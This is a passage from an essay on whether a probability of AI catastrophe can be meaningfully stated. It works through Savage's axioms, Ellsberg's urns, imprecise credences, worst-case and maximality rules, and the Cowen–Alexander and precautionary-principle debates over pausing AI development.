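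The restriction matters because, on Binmore's reading, Savage thought people build their probabilities from a jumble of gut feelings. A person imagines each way that events might go and asks what they would believe afterwards. The answers usually contradict one another, so the person adjusts them until they are consistent. This produces a single set of starting probabilities from which all the later beliefs follow by Bayes's rule. Someone who can't imagine what they might learn can't complete this process. Binmore compares applying Savage's theory everywhere to using flat geometry on a round earth, which works well for small triangles but fails for very large ones, whose angles add up to more than 180 degrees.

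AI is a large world by this standard. In 2015 hardly anyone could have worked out how worried they would be if programs trained to predict the next word turned out to write working software. So Binmore has a good answer to anyone who thinks Savage proved that a rational person must have a p(doom), but a weaker answer to the argument from votes. A legislator can compare the cost of a rule with *p*/2 × 200 without having foreseen every discovery about AI, though when something unforeseen happens, the legislator may have to discard the estimate rather than update it. Binmore himself still uses numbers. For events that someone had never considered, he suggests an upper and a lower probability, and evaluates a gamble using an average of the two.

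### Coherent beliefs with nothing behind them

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, find the axioms attractive but argue that it is sometimes more rational to break them. They imagine that your university advertises a talk called "Cydophines and Abordites". You have no idea whether these are enzymes, grammatical structures in an ancient language or objects in algebra. If asked for the probability that all cydophines are abordites, you could say 72.3% without contradicting yourself. You could also say 50%, but the principle of indifference is a poor reason for that. Gilboa and colleagues think it is irrational to pick a number arbitrarily and insist that it is the probability.

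Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler conclude that rationality has at least two requirements. A person's beliefs and choices should be coherent, meaning that they fit together, and the beliefs should also be justified by evidence and reasoning. Savage's axioms cover only coherence, so someone who is certain that smoking is harmless can satisfy all of them. Their *Rationality of Belief* (2004) describes a graduate student who is certain that he is one of the best economists in the world. When he fails his exams, he applies Bayes's rule correctly and concludes that his professors aren't clever enough to appreciate him. Gilboa and colleagues compare coherence to the moral principle of treating equals equally, which a person could follow by being equally cruel to everyone.

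Gilboa and colleagues' more serious example is a public health official who has to decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard set for newborn babies. The vaccine would prevent deaths from a virus but would also cause some deaths, and nobody knows the probabilities. Some babies will probably die whatever the official decides, and the official will have to face their parents. Gilboa and colleagues don't think it would be rational to make up probabilities and act on them. They take the same view of a government that is considering war against a country suspected of building nuclear weapons. If war is the best choice at a probability of 90% and peace is the best choice at 20%, the government shouldn't go to war because it arbitrarily chose 90%.

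Gilboa and colleagues describe two ways an official can decide without a probability. The official can keep to a default, such as current medical practice, unless there is good reason to depart from it. This gives up completeness, because the official does not judge which option is better. The official can instead use a worst-case rule, which gives up the sure-thing principle. They admit that neither approach is perfectly rational, since defaults favour the status quo and the sure-thing principle is very hard to reject. They think that in some situations no choice is perfectly rational.

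People who are cautious about unknown odds can make choices that fit no probability. Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests that they think the chance of blue is below 1/3. But they would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue", which suggests that they think it is above 1/3. In both cases they prefer the bet whose chances they know. So not everyone who acts is relying on a probability, though a Bayesian can still say that they should be.

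Everyone knows more about AI than about cydophines. The vaccine example is better, but Gilboa and colleagues make their case easier by letting the official choose only between an arbitrary number and no number. An official who knew how the virus spreads and how similar vaccines had performed could give a rough estimate and some reasons for it. A p(doom) of 10.4% may well be as arbitrary as the 72.3%, but a person could have decent reasons to think the risk is above 1%.

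### Choosing anyway

A Bayesian will answer that the official still has to include the vaccine or leave it out. Suppose the virus would kill 50 babies without the vaccine, and the vaccine would prevent all of these deaths but cause 20 others. Leaving it out is then right only if causing a death is at least 2.5 times as bad as failing to prevent one. Some people believe roughly this, and they can defend it openly as a view about values. But the official can't avoid the comparison by calling one option a default.

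There is also a practical argument for stating the number: people have to act, and they will somehow weigh how bad outcomes could be against how likely they are, so they may reason better if they write the probabilities down. *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* responds with the example of someone who sits down at a poker table without knowing the rules, or even what a card game is. This person should ask what everyone is doing before estimating the chances of various hands. The essay suggests that people who argue about percentages for AI often disagree about something more basic, such as which developments matter at all. This is good advice for anyone who has time to ask questions, but a legislature that votes this month has to act before it has the answers. It can make a rough estimate while it keeps asking.

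Suppose someone who refuses to state a probability backs the cheap rule because of the danger of catastrophe, and agrees that the loss would be 200 units and that the rule would halve the risk. To be consistent, they can't also maintain that nobody can say anything about whether the chance is above 1%. Even if they think the evidence warrants no credence at all, they have to accept a rough lower bound or explain their vote in some other way, for example by saying that they follow a worst-case rule.

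They have not conceded a specific probability, since 2% and 9% lead to the same votes. They also haven't conceded that the evidence justifies the bound, because choices show at most what a person believes, not whether the belief is well grounded. They can still think it would be wrong to publish a number or base a law on one. So the argument from action mainly weakens the strongest form of refusal and barely affects the others.

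People who rely on a default, such as Narayanan and Kapoor's presumption against restricting people's freedom, can to some extent avoid revealing even a rough bound on the probability. Few people would keep this default if they were sure that the chance of catastrophe was 50%, so one can ask how high the chance would have to be before they gave it up. Suppose someone answers 10%. Keeping the default shows only that nobody has convinced them that the chance is above 10%, and they may have no view about whether it is below. This position is consistent, but it puts the whole burden of proof on the people who want the rule.

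## Can a range of probabilities replace a single number?

Many people who won't give a single probability of AI catastrophe would be comfortable with an imprecise credence, such as a range from 0.1% to 20%. Defenders of imprecise credences hold that the range is the person's actual belief. On their view, the person has no hidden best guess of, say, 5%, and wouldn't reach one by thinking harder about the same evidence.

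### Why thin evidence might call for a range

In 1961 the American economist Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, each holding 100 balls that are either red or black. One urn has 50 of each colour, and you know nothing about the mixture in the other. You name a colour, draw a ball, and win $100 if it matches. Many people would rather draw from the known urn whichever colour they have to name. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn explains this, because red and black can't both be less than 50% likely.

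A range of probabilities explains the preference for the known urn. If the chance of red in the unknown urn could be anything from 0% to 100%, a bet on either colour there has an expected value somewhere between $0 and $100. A bet on the known urn has an expected value of exactly $50, so a cautious person who compares the lowest values will choose the known urn both times.

As Chandler points out in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, the same caution reproduces people's usual choices with the earlier urn of 30 red balls and 60 blue or yellow ones, a version of Ellsberg's three-colour urn, which had black balls instead of blue. With a prize of $100, the bets are worth:

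| Bet | Lowest expected value | Highest expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Red | $33 | $33 |
| Blue | $0 | $67 |
| Not red | $67 | $67 |
| Not blue | $33 | $100 |

Someone who compares the lowest values bets on red rather than blue, and on "not red" rather than "not blue", as many people do.

Ellsberg's urns are better evidence about how people choose than about what they believe, since a person could have a credence of exactly 50% in red and still dislike unknown odds. The philosopher James Joyce argues more directly that imprecise credences are "the proper response to unspecific evidence", in a passage quoted in Elga's *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010). Elga disagrees with Joyce but gives a good example of such evidence. A stranger on the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. To estimate the probability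 that the next object is toothpaste, you have no statistics about such bags and no theory of what people put in them. Thinking faster wouldn't help, because the evidence seems too thin to support 54% rather than 18%.

Joyce also argues that a precise credence commits you to more than you know. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, discusses Joyce's example of a coin from a factory that makes coins of every possible bias. If you spread your confidence evenly over the biases, every number of heads in 100 tosses, from 0 to 100, is equally likely. Your credence in getting fewer than 17 heads is then 17/101, which is 1/606 more than the chance of rolling a one with a fair die. You would therefore have to think it a mistake to bet on rolling a one instead of on getting fewer than 17 heads. Joyce doubts that anyone's ignorance about a coin can justify such a fine distinction.

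Scott Alexander, who gives a p(doom) and defends doing so, uses three coins to argue that a single number is enough. In one version, you have tested the first coin and know it is fair, you know the second is biased but not towards which side, and you know nothing about the third. Your credence in heads is 50% for all three. In Alexander's view, the 50% describes how the possible outcomes balance, and you can say separately how much you know.

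A precise Bayesian can put numbers on the difference between the coins. Suppose each lands heads ten times in a row. Your credence that the next toss will be heads stays at 50% for the fair coin. It rises to about 80% for the biased coin, if you knew that it favoured one side by 80 to 20 but not which. For the unknown coin, Laplace's rule of succession gives 11/12, or about 92%. So someone can state a p(doom) of 10% and add that a year of new evidence could easily move it to 2% or 40%.

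This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a single number must hide how little the speaker knows, but it doesn't quite answer Joyce, who would ask why the number is 10%. The coins make choosing a number look easier than it is, because heads and tails are symmetrical in a way that catastrophe and its absence are not.

### Three ways to decide with a range

To calculate an expected value you need one probability, so someone with a range needs another way to choose. It helps to follow Carr and imagine a committee. All its members have the same evidence, and each has a different exact probability from the range. Philosophers and economists have proposed several rules for turning the members' opinions into a decision, including these:

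- **The worst-case rule.** Find the lowest expected value that any member gives each option, and choose the option whose lowest value is highest. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out this rule in 1989.
- **Maximality.** Prefer one option to another only if every member gives it a higher expected value. You may choose any option that no single alternative beats unanimously.
- **E-admissibility.** You may choose any option that at least one member considers the best available.

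Take the cheaper of the two AI regulations from the legislature example, which costs 1 unit and halves the chance *p* of a loss of 200. The committee's probabilities run from 0.1% to 20%. The expected values at the two ends are:

| | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| No regulation | −0.2 | −40 |
| Regulation | −1.1 | −21 |

The net value of the regulation therefore runs from −0.9 to +19. It is negative when *p* is below 1% and positive when *p* is above 1%, so maximality leaves you without a preference. E-admissibility also allows either choice. Under the worst-case rule you back the regulation, because the worst expected value is −21 with it and −40 without it.

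Maximality and E-admissibility can differ when there are three options. Suppose the legislature could also pass a weaker regulation that costs 0.6 and cuts the chance of catastrophe by a fifth. It is worth 40*p* − 0.6, compared with 100*p* − 1 for the full regulation. E-admissibility excludes the weaker regulation because no member thinks it is best. Those who put *p* above about 0.7% prefer the full regulation to it, and the rest prefer no regulation to it. Maximality allows it because it beats the full regulation at *p* = 0.1% and no regulation at *p* = 20%, so the members don't unanimously prefer either alternative to it.

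A range of "0.1% to 20%" doesn't determine what someone would do unless they also choose a decision rule. Under the worst-case rule, they will back any regulation that halves the risk for less than 20 units, exactly as a precise Bayesian with a p(doom) of 20% would, even though the range sounds more moderate. Under maximality, they have no preference about a regulation that halves the risk if it costs between 0.1 and 20 units, and have to decide on other grounds.

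### Refusing a sure five dollars

Elga argues that no rule for choosing with a range of probabilities is satisfactory. Suppose someone offers you two bets on whether it will rain tomorrow, one after the other. With bet A you lose $10 if it rains and win $15 if it doesn't. With bet B you win $15 if it rains and lose $10 if it doesn't. You know in advance that you will get both offers, you care only about the money, and you will learn nothing about the weather between them. If you accept both bets, you win $5 whether or not it rains.

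A person with one exact credence in rain always takes at least one of the bets, because bet A is worth taking if the credence is below 60%, bet B is worth taking if it is above 40%, and every number meets at least one of these conditions. If your credence is instead a range from 10% to 80%, the expected value of bet A ranges from −$5 to $12.50, and that of bet B from −$7.50 to $10. Under maximality or E-admissibility, you may then refuse A and afterwards refuse B, which leaves you with nothing when taking both would have guaranteed you $5. A government could similarly reject two measures one after the other, each because its benefits are unproven, when adopting both was certain to bring a net benefit.

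Elga considers several ways to avoid this result. You could bet as though your credence were the midpoint of the range, 45%. But then you must put a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, and evidence too thin to justify a credence of 45% is also too thin to justify that value. Or your range could shrink when you act, so that refusing bet A leaves you with 60% to 80% and you then accept bet B. But by the same reasoning, putting on a rain poncho would make you more confident that it will rain.

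You could also judge the choices as a sequence, so that refusing bet B is acceptable by itself but irrational after you have refused bet A. Elga responds with the example of Sally, who cares only about money. When she decides on B, she stands to gain or lose the same amounts whether or not she has already refused A, so it is hard to see why she must accept B in one case and not the other. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational person has exact credences. Isaac Levi, an early defender of imprecise credences, anticipated this kind of problem and accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets.

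Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's argument depends on assumptions that are too strong, and that a person with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler shows how to do this with the worst-case rule, if you think ahead. Mahtani (2016) works through the numbers in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*. If you have accepted A, accepting B gives you a sure $5, while refusing it has a worst expected value of −$5, so you accept B. If you have refused A, accepting B has a worst expected value of −$7.50, while refusing it gives you $0, so you refuse B. Your decision about A is therefore a choice between taking both bets, which gives you $5, and taking neither, which gives you nothing, so you accept both.

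Chandler's proof requires that you are sure you will choose rationally when the second bet comes, that your beliefs won't change, and that you will remember what you did. Even under these conditions, maximality and E-admissibility still allow you to refuse both bets. So Chandler's reply gives people with imprecise credences a reason to prefer the worst-case rule.

That rule has its own strange consequence, which Carr mentions. It can lead you to turn down free information. Suppose a bet costs $4 and pays $10 if a fair coin, already tossed and hidden, landed heads, so your expected profit is $1. A friend has seen the coin and also knows whether some claim is true. You have no idea about the claim, so your credence in it ranges from 0% to 100%. The friend offers to tell you whether "the coin landed heads" and the claim are either both true or both false. Either answer ties the coin to the claim,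 so your credence in heads would also range from 0% to 100%. Your worst expected result would then be a $4 loss, and you would refuse the bet. Because you know this beforehand, you would rather not be told.

Mahtani argues that people with imprecise credences can't think ahead. Suppose you are unsure whether to pay 45 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains in London on a distant New Year's Day. You might buy it on a whim and refuse the same ticket five minutes later. Mahtani thinks this instability is typical of imprecise credences. Bet B raises the same problem. Once you have refused A, taking B is like paying 40 cents for a $1 ticket, and 40% is well within your range of 10% to 80%, so you can't predict whether you will take it. A satisfactory rule would have to allow for this instability and still explain why it is irrational to refuse both bets. Mahtani thinks rules about plans or sequences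 might do this, although they still face Elga's objections.

This seems right about how people with no firm view usually behave. It is a weaker objection to the worst-case rule as advice, because someone who deliberately adopts the rule and sticks to it becomes predictable. Institutions can also avoid the problem by considering related measures together. If you could choose at the outset between taking both bets and taking neither, even maximality would rule out taking neither, because taking both leaves you $5 better off at every probability.

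Elga's conclusion also gives limited support to any particular p(doom). Elga says explicitly that the same evidence may permit several different exact credences, so a person could accept the whole argument and still believe that nothing they know makes 5% a better answer than 6%.

### Where the range begins and ends

If the evidence about AI is too thin to justify a probability of 5% rather than 6%, it also seems too thin to justify a range of 0.1% to 20% rather than 0.09% to 21%. Carr thinks this problem undermines the main reason for using a range.

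A defender of ranges could say that the evidence permits many different ranges, but a precise Bayesian could say the same about single numbers. The defender could instead say that you should use the whole range from 0% to 100% unless you know the objective chances. But you hardly ever know these, so you could hardly ever be more confident of one thing than of another. In the regulation example, someone who chooses by the worst case would then have to act as if catastrophe were certain.

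A more attractive answer is that the range has blurred edges. For example, 5% might be clearly compatible with the evidence, 20% borderline, and 60% clearly excluded. You could represent this by giving each probability a weight. Carr points out that a precise Bayesian can already do this with credences about which credence the evidence supports. You can then average the probabilities by their weights to get one number, so you no longer need the range. Carr proposes that you should have an exact credence and be unsure whether it is the right one. Carr answers Joyce's factory coin example in the same way, by saying that you can have a credence of 17/101 without being sure that your evidence justifies it.

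Carr deliberately doesn't say which exact credence to have. Averaging over the range to get one brings back the problem with the principle of indifference, because the result depends on the choice of weights. For a range of 0.1% to 20%, the average is about 10% if every percentage gets equal weight and about 3.8% if every power of ten does. A regulation that halves the risk and costs 5 units would be worth having at 10% but not at 3.8%.

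On Carr's view, stating an exact credence doesn't imply that the evidence determines that exact number. Geoffrey Hinton comes close to what Carr recommends when he gives 10% while admitting that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate.

In practice, the exact endpoints often don't matter. If you lower the bottom of the range from 0.1% to 0.05%, the committee still disagrees about the regulation that costs 1 unit. If you raise the top from 20% to 25%, the worst-case comparison changes from −21 against −40 to −26 against −50, and the regulation is still the better choice. An endpoint needs a careful defence only when a small change to it would change the decision, for example when the threshold is 1% and the range could start at either 0.9% or 1.1%. But this also helps the precise Bayesian, who needn't defend 10% against 9% or 11% when the threshold is 1%.

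### Whether an AI pause would help

DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, defends ranges with the example of a pause in AI development. A pause could give researchers time to make AI safe and governments time to prepare. It could also come too early for the safety research to be useful, or hold back only the careful companies while reckless ones catch up. You might think for a long time and still be unable to say whether a pause is more likely to reduce the risk of existential catastrophe or to increase it. DiGiovanni thinks you may then suspend judgement, and uses a range of about 45% to 65% for the chance that a pause would help.

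Suspending judgement about whether a pause would help is different from thinking the chance is exactly 50%. Suppose you put the chance at 45–65%. The number of people who have signed an open letter calling for a pause then rises from nearly 34,000 to 40,000, and you take this as slight evidence that a pause would help. Someone at exactly 50% would move to, say, 51% and favour the pause. Your range might move to 46–66%, which still includes 50%, so you would remain undecided.

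DiGiovanni combines ranges with maximality. When you can't say which option has better consequences overall, you can choose on other grounds, such as a moral duty to stop harm that is happening now. This could suit people like Narayanan and Kapoor, who think governments need a strong justification for restricting freedom. A legislator who can't tell from their range whether a regulation would be better overall could vote against it because it restricts freedom without a strong justification. Another with the same range could vote for it out of a duty to protect children already alive, so their disagreement would be about values.

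DiGiovanni admits that the exact endpoints of a range are partly arbitrary, but thinks a range is less arbitrary than a point. Averaging the range into a single number doesn't remove the arbitrariness, because you may have no better reason for the weights than for choosing a single number directly. One argument for single numbers is that superforecasters' tournament forecasts became less accurate when researchers rounded them. DiGiovanni replies that their success is some reason to think people can be precise about politics over the next few months, but that the evidence may support only a range for how far it carries over to the distant future.

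The main complaint about maximality is that it rarely gives an answer. DiGiovanni reports an argument by the philosopher Andreas Mogensen that maximality can't even rank the Against Malaria Foundation above the Make-a-Wish Foundation. Saving lives affects population growth, which affects the economy, technology and the risk of extinction, and some plausible ways of weighing these effects favour one charity while others favour the other. DiGiovanni blames maximality less than the attempt to add up every consequence for the whole future. Maximality can still guide someone who only wants to avoid injury this afternoon, because every reasonable probability favours walking on the pavement over walking in the middle of the road.

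In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's later work on this problem. In one entry, listed in EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), JohannWolfgang uses the example of the AI pause to argue against maximality. Under maximality, a range of 45% to 65% allows you to support the pause, oppose it or do nothing, because supporting it is best at 65% and worst at 45%. Only the two ends of the range affect this result. The range leans towards the pause, but the lean doesn't change which options are allowed, so JohannWolfgang argues that you might as well have had exactly even odds.

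The complaint about the lean is fair. But your range isn't quite equivalent to even odds, because the extra signatures would persuade a person at exactly 50% and would leave you undecided. Whether that is an advantage depends on what you think of small pieces of evidence. It seems odd to ignore them all until one pushes the bottom of the range past 50%, and then to be fully convinced.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed replacing maximality's yes-or-no verdicts with degrees of preference. One of his formulas divides the difference between the midpoints of the two options' expected-value ranges by the sum of the ranges' half-widths (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*). For the regulation that costs 1 unit, the midpoints are −11.05 with it and −20.1 without it, and the half-widths are 9.95 and 19.9. The regulation is better to degree 9.05/29.85, or about 0.3, where 0 means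 no preference.

Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, objected that the verdict can change when you add the same background consequences to both options. In the regulation example, if you measure everything relative to having no regulation, that option is worth exactly 0 and the regulation is worth between −0.9 and +19. The choice is the same, but the degree rises to 9.05/9.95, or about 0.9. The formula also relies on midpoints, so Elga's objection to them still applies. In this case, the formula favours whatever a precise Bayesian with a p(doom) of 10.05% would choose.

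Elliott Thornley won first prize for arguing that people who use ranges can rule out more options than maximality suggests. If an option isn't best at any probability in the range, some random mixture of other options usually beats it at all of them. For example, tossing a coin between the full regulation and no regulation is worth 50*p* − 0.5, which is higher than the weaker regulation's 40*p* − 0.6 whatever *p* is. Clifton liked the argument but replied that being best at one probability is very weak support for an option, since it may look terrible at another.

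The competition attracted 76 essays. The three judges, Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, said that the winning essays had not significantly changed their minds, and they didn't award a separate prize of up to $50,000. This is only weak evidence that DiGiovanni's argument is sound, because DiGiovanni was judging criticism of that argument, much of DiGiovanni's 2025 essay draws on earlier writing with Clifton, and Mogensen had argued for a similar conclusion.

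The pause also shows how much the earlier regulation example depended on assuming that the regulation would work. Suppose some committee members think it would raise the chance of catastrophe by a tenth instead of halving it. At *p* = 20%, the expected value of regulating is then −45, compared with −40 for doing nothing, and the worst-case rule now favours doing nothing.

### Testing both approaches on simulated choices

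One could try to settle the matter by finding out who makes better decisions. *The Learning Trap*, another competition entry from 2026, tries this with simulated agents, including a precise Bayesian and an agent with imprecise credences. It criticizes the debate for not getting past an exchange of intuitions.

DiGiovanni had already questioned such comparisons in 2025. To average results over many artificial problems, you have to decide how common each kind of problem is, which is close to what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a regulation costs 15 units and would halve the chance of a loss of 200. A precise Bayesian with a credence of 10% rejects it, and a worst-case chooser with a range of 0.1% to 20% accepts it. If the true risks in the simulation average 10%, the worst-case chooser does 5 units worse per decision than the Bayesian, on average. If they average 18%, the worst-case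 chooser does 3 units better. Whoever programs the simulation chooses the average risk, so the results can't show which approach is better for AI unless we already know roughly how large the risk is.

A simulation can be more informative about learning. Someone who always avoids unfamiliar options may never find out that one of them is good, while someone who acts on a rough guess will sometimes try it and can then correct the guess. This is an advantage of having a best guess for most technologies, but a much smaller one when the mistake to be corrected is human extinction.

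## Does not knowing favour going ahead or holding back?

People who agree that nobody knows the chance of an AI catastrophe can still disagree about what to do. The economist Tyler Cowen concludes that we should go ahead, while supporters of the precautionary principle conclude that we should hold back. They are like two hikers at a frozen lake who don't know how thick the ice is. One has no particular reason to think it will break and wants to walk across, while the other has no particular reason to think it will hold and wants to go round.

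### Cowen's case for taking the plunge

Cowen (2023), in his March blog essay *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, argues that AI is a change on the scale of the printing press or fire, so nobody can foresee its effects, and the right response to predictions of extinction is "radical agnosticism". Nobody in Gutenberg's time had any real idea what printing would bring. It helped to produce the scientific and industrial revolutions, but it also spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler, and Cowen thinks it may have contributed to the wars of religion. He thinks anyone replaying history would still choose to have it. He says much the same about fire, which must have seemed a very bad idea to anyone listing the ways it could kill people.

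Cowen also explains why clever people become so worried. Destroying is easier than creating, so one sentence can describe how AI might kill everyone, while describing how a transformed society would hold together takes a great deal of work. He says people get gloomier the longer they argue about the future and mistake their gloom for knowledge, which he calls an "illusion of predictability". He is probably partly right. If long arguments tend to make people too pessimistic, someone who has argued themselves into a p(doom) of 30% should lower it, perhaps to 10%. But 10% would still be alarming, and Cowen doesn't show that correcting for the bias would bring anyone's estimate close to zero.

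He adds that every specific scenario is unlikely, including extinction. But extinction covers many scenarios. Suppose there were 200 possible stories of the next century, each with a 0.5% chance of coming true. If everyone dies in 40 of them, the chance of extinction is 20%.

The historical examples are also weaker than they look. People recovered from the fires and the wars, so they could go on to enjoy the benefits. And if an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be left to study history, so the historical record can only contain inventions that humanity survived.

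### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Scott Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that Cowen had committed the "safe uncertainty fallacy", arguing that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander thinks people used to make the same mistake about when powerful AI would arrive. They had no idea, so they assumed it was decades away, but since 2017 AI has advanced faster than most of them expected.

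Alexander looks for a better argument in Cowen's essay. Perhaps Cowen means that things very rarely kill humanity, so without strong evidence we should stick with a very low probability. Alexander replies that we would have no past cases by which to judge an alien starship, but nobody would conclude that it was harmless. Or Cowen may mean that extinction is only one of many possible outcomes. That argument repeats the mistake of treating them all as equally likely.

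The remaining possibility is that an unproven danger should count as zero. Alexander's example is the coronavirus that appeared in Wuhan. Doctors found no studies of whether it spread between people, so there was no evidence either way, but they announced that there was "no evidence" that it did and opposed quarantines.

The starship example shows that ignorance doesn't make a thing safe. It is weaker evidence that ignorance makes a thing dangerous, because we know the ship's builders have far better technology than we do, and someone frightened of the ship is reasoning from that fact. Alexander would presumably agree, since he wants Cowen to argue about the details of AI instead of declaring them unknowable.

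His reply is not entirely fair to Cowen, though. The passages he quotes leave out Cowen's answer to an obvious objection, that nobody would board a plane without any idea whether it could land. Cowen thinks the relative safety and slow technological change that Americans have enjoyed for most of their lives are ending whatever they do about AI, so they should ask whether they will at least gain something from the change. In his view, going ahead could bring them the benefits of cheap intelligence, including help with other threats to humanity, and keep China from leading in AI.

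### Can Cowen do without a probability?

This argument doesn't require a p(doom) because, as in Gowers's calculation, only the change in the risk matters. Suppose a catastrophe would be a loss of 200 units, and going ahead with AI brings 1 unit more in ordinary benefits than holding back. Going ahead is then better unless it raises the chance of catastrophe by more than half a percentage point (0.5% × 200 = 1). If the extra benefits are worth 20 units, going ahead is better unless it raises the chance by more than ten percentage points.

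So Cowen can admit that he has no idea how likely a catastrophe is, but he still needs a view about how much going ahead would add to the risk, and he has one. In 2023 he thought that international cooperation was not on the table and that China would take the lead if America waited. His March 2026 column in The Free Press argues similarly that America's enemies won't slow AI down even if America does. In August 2026 he wrote that "not much" could stop AI or significantly slow it down. These are predictions, and so is his belief that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad. They may be right, but they show that he is much more agnostic about extinction than about the benefits of AI or the behaviour of China.

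He could instead defend a general rule that societies should allow new technologies unless someone makes a very strong case against them. ITIF (2019), an American technology policy think tank, calls something like this the "innovation principle" and complains that proposals to regulate AI focus too much on hypothetical worst cases. One advantage of a rule over judging each case separately is that it protects people from being talked into things. Investors who know they are easily swayed by a good story may do well to ignore all hot tips, even though some are good.

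A rule like this is justified by its average results over many technologies, but only if society survives the failures. Suppose a country approves 100 technologies, of which 99 bring a gain of 1 unit each and one causes a loss of 20. The net gain is 79 units, and the country can keep using the rule. If the one failure kills everyone, there are no further gains. Few people would apply the innovation principle to a new biological weapon, so the rule needs an exception for technologies that society might not survive. Cowen and Alexander disagree about whether AI falls under that exception, and the rule can't settle the question.

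### Planning for the worst case

A respectable argument also supports the opposite conclusion. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, asks when a regulator who can't assign probabilities should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He begins with an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. If you choose A, you will either receive $100 or be shot. If you choose B, you will either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. B seems clearly better, even though you know nothing about the odds.

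Gardiner took his conditions for choosing this way from John Rawls's theory of justice. The chooser can't rely on any probabilities, cares very little about what they might gain beyond the safe option, and could hardly accept the worst outcome of the risky one. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. Sunstein points out in a footnote that dismissing a threat as unrealistic already involves some judgement of its probability. So even this argument for caution doesn't start from complete ignorance.

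AI catastrophe seems to meet two of Rawls's conditions, because the probabilities are unreliable and extinction is about as unacceptable as an outcome can be. But most people care a great deal about the benefits AI might bring. Sunstein thinks that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, and he wants regulators to consider possible "miracles" as well as disasters. This is a strong objection to a permanent ban but a weaker one to a delay of a year or two, which would postpone most of the gains rather than eliminate them, although some people might die during the delay of diseases that AI could have helped cure.

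The worst-case rule gives some silly results if it is followed without exceptions. Sunstein imagines a technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or might lose $10 million. The rule would require a regulator to ban it, although a country could easily absorb the loss. He also imagines a society facing up to a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability. If it spends whatever is necessary to eliminate the first, it may have nothing left for the others, or for an ordinary disaster that has a 90% chance of happening.

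Sunstein therefore recommends the rule mainly when one option has a far worse worst case than the other and avoiding that option means giving up fairly little. He doesn't think any simple rule works in the hardest cases. He still thinks it reasonable to take strong measures against a possible catastrophe, including one from AI, when waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He argues that we will sleep better, and he doesn't much mind if we take too many precautions. That attitude is sensible when precautions only cost money, but some precautions against AI might themselves be dangerous.

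### When the precaution is dangerous too

The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) gives a fairly modest version, in which a lack of full scientific certainty must not delay cost-effective measures to prevent environmental damage. Under this version, a factory owner can't justify delay by arguing that nobody has yet proved the river is poisonous, which is the safe uncertainty fallacy again. But the principle doesn't specify what to do about the river, and a regulator still has to work out which measures are cost-effective.

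*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) takes a fuller version of the precautionary principle from the European Commission. Under this version, regulators should act if the harm is uncertain, it would be serious or irreversible, and doing nothing is riskier than taking proportionate measures. The last condition requires comparing risks, which people who refuse to give a probability say they can't do. A similar problem arises in the debate about whether AI systems could suffer. According to *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026), the principle protects any AI with a significant probability of being sentient, so people who can't tell whether an AI meets that threshold can't confidently apply it.

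Stopping AI development is the hardest case. In the summer of 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders asked the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for a pause. Londoño (2026) rejected this as the wrong solution in *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published a couple of months before Sanders's request, warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely lets the least cautious developers catch up.

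Suppose a halt by today's leading AI companies could let a more careless company take the lead. Then the worst outcome of either going ahead or halting is that a company builds an AI that kills everyone, so someone who compares only the worst outcomes has no reason to prefer either. If the precautionary principle forbids anything that might cause extinction, it forbids both. To choose between them, a government has to judge which is more likely to end in disaster, and it can't base that judgement on ignorance.

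Anthropic has an obvious interest in this argument, because a company that stopped alone would lose business to its rivals. But Anthropic also expects that it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did so. Several companies in different countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another, and checking would be difficult because training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos.

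The danger of losing the lead is mostly an argument against stopping alone, or under an agreement that others can secretly break. The danger also depends on how long the halt lasts. A developer that is a year ahead and stops for three months should still be about nine months ahead. Governments can investigate how far behind the rivals are and how easily they could cheat, even if nobody can calculate the probability of catastrophe.

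### Who has to prove what

When the evidence doesn't settle a dispute, people often argue about who has to produce more of it. Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, puts the burden on those who fear extinction. He thinks they haven't made a convincing case and are too willing to give the state more power to reduce an uncertain risk. More recently he has challenged them to turn their fears into investment advice. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replies that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him optimistic advice, such as to buy shares in Nvidia, and that it paid off well. That advice is consistent with their fears, because AI companies could make enormous profits for years and then cause a disaster.

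In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, advocates of restrictions have to justify the high risk estimates they rely on, so the burden of evidence is "asymmetric". Narayanan and Kapoor therefore examine the reasons forecasters might overestimate the risk and set aside the reasons they might underestimate it.

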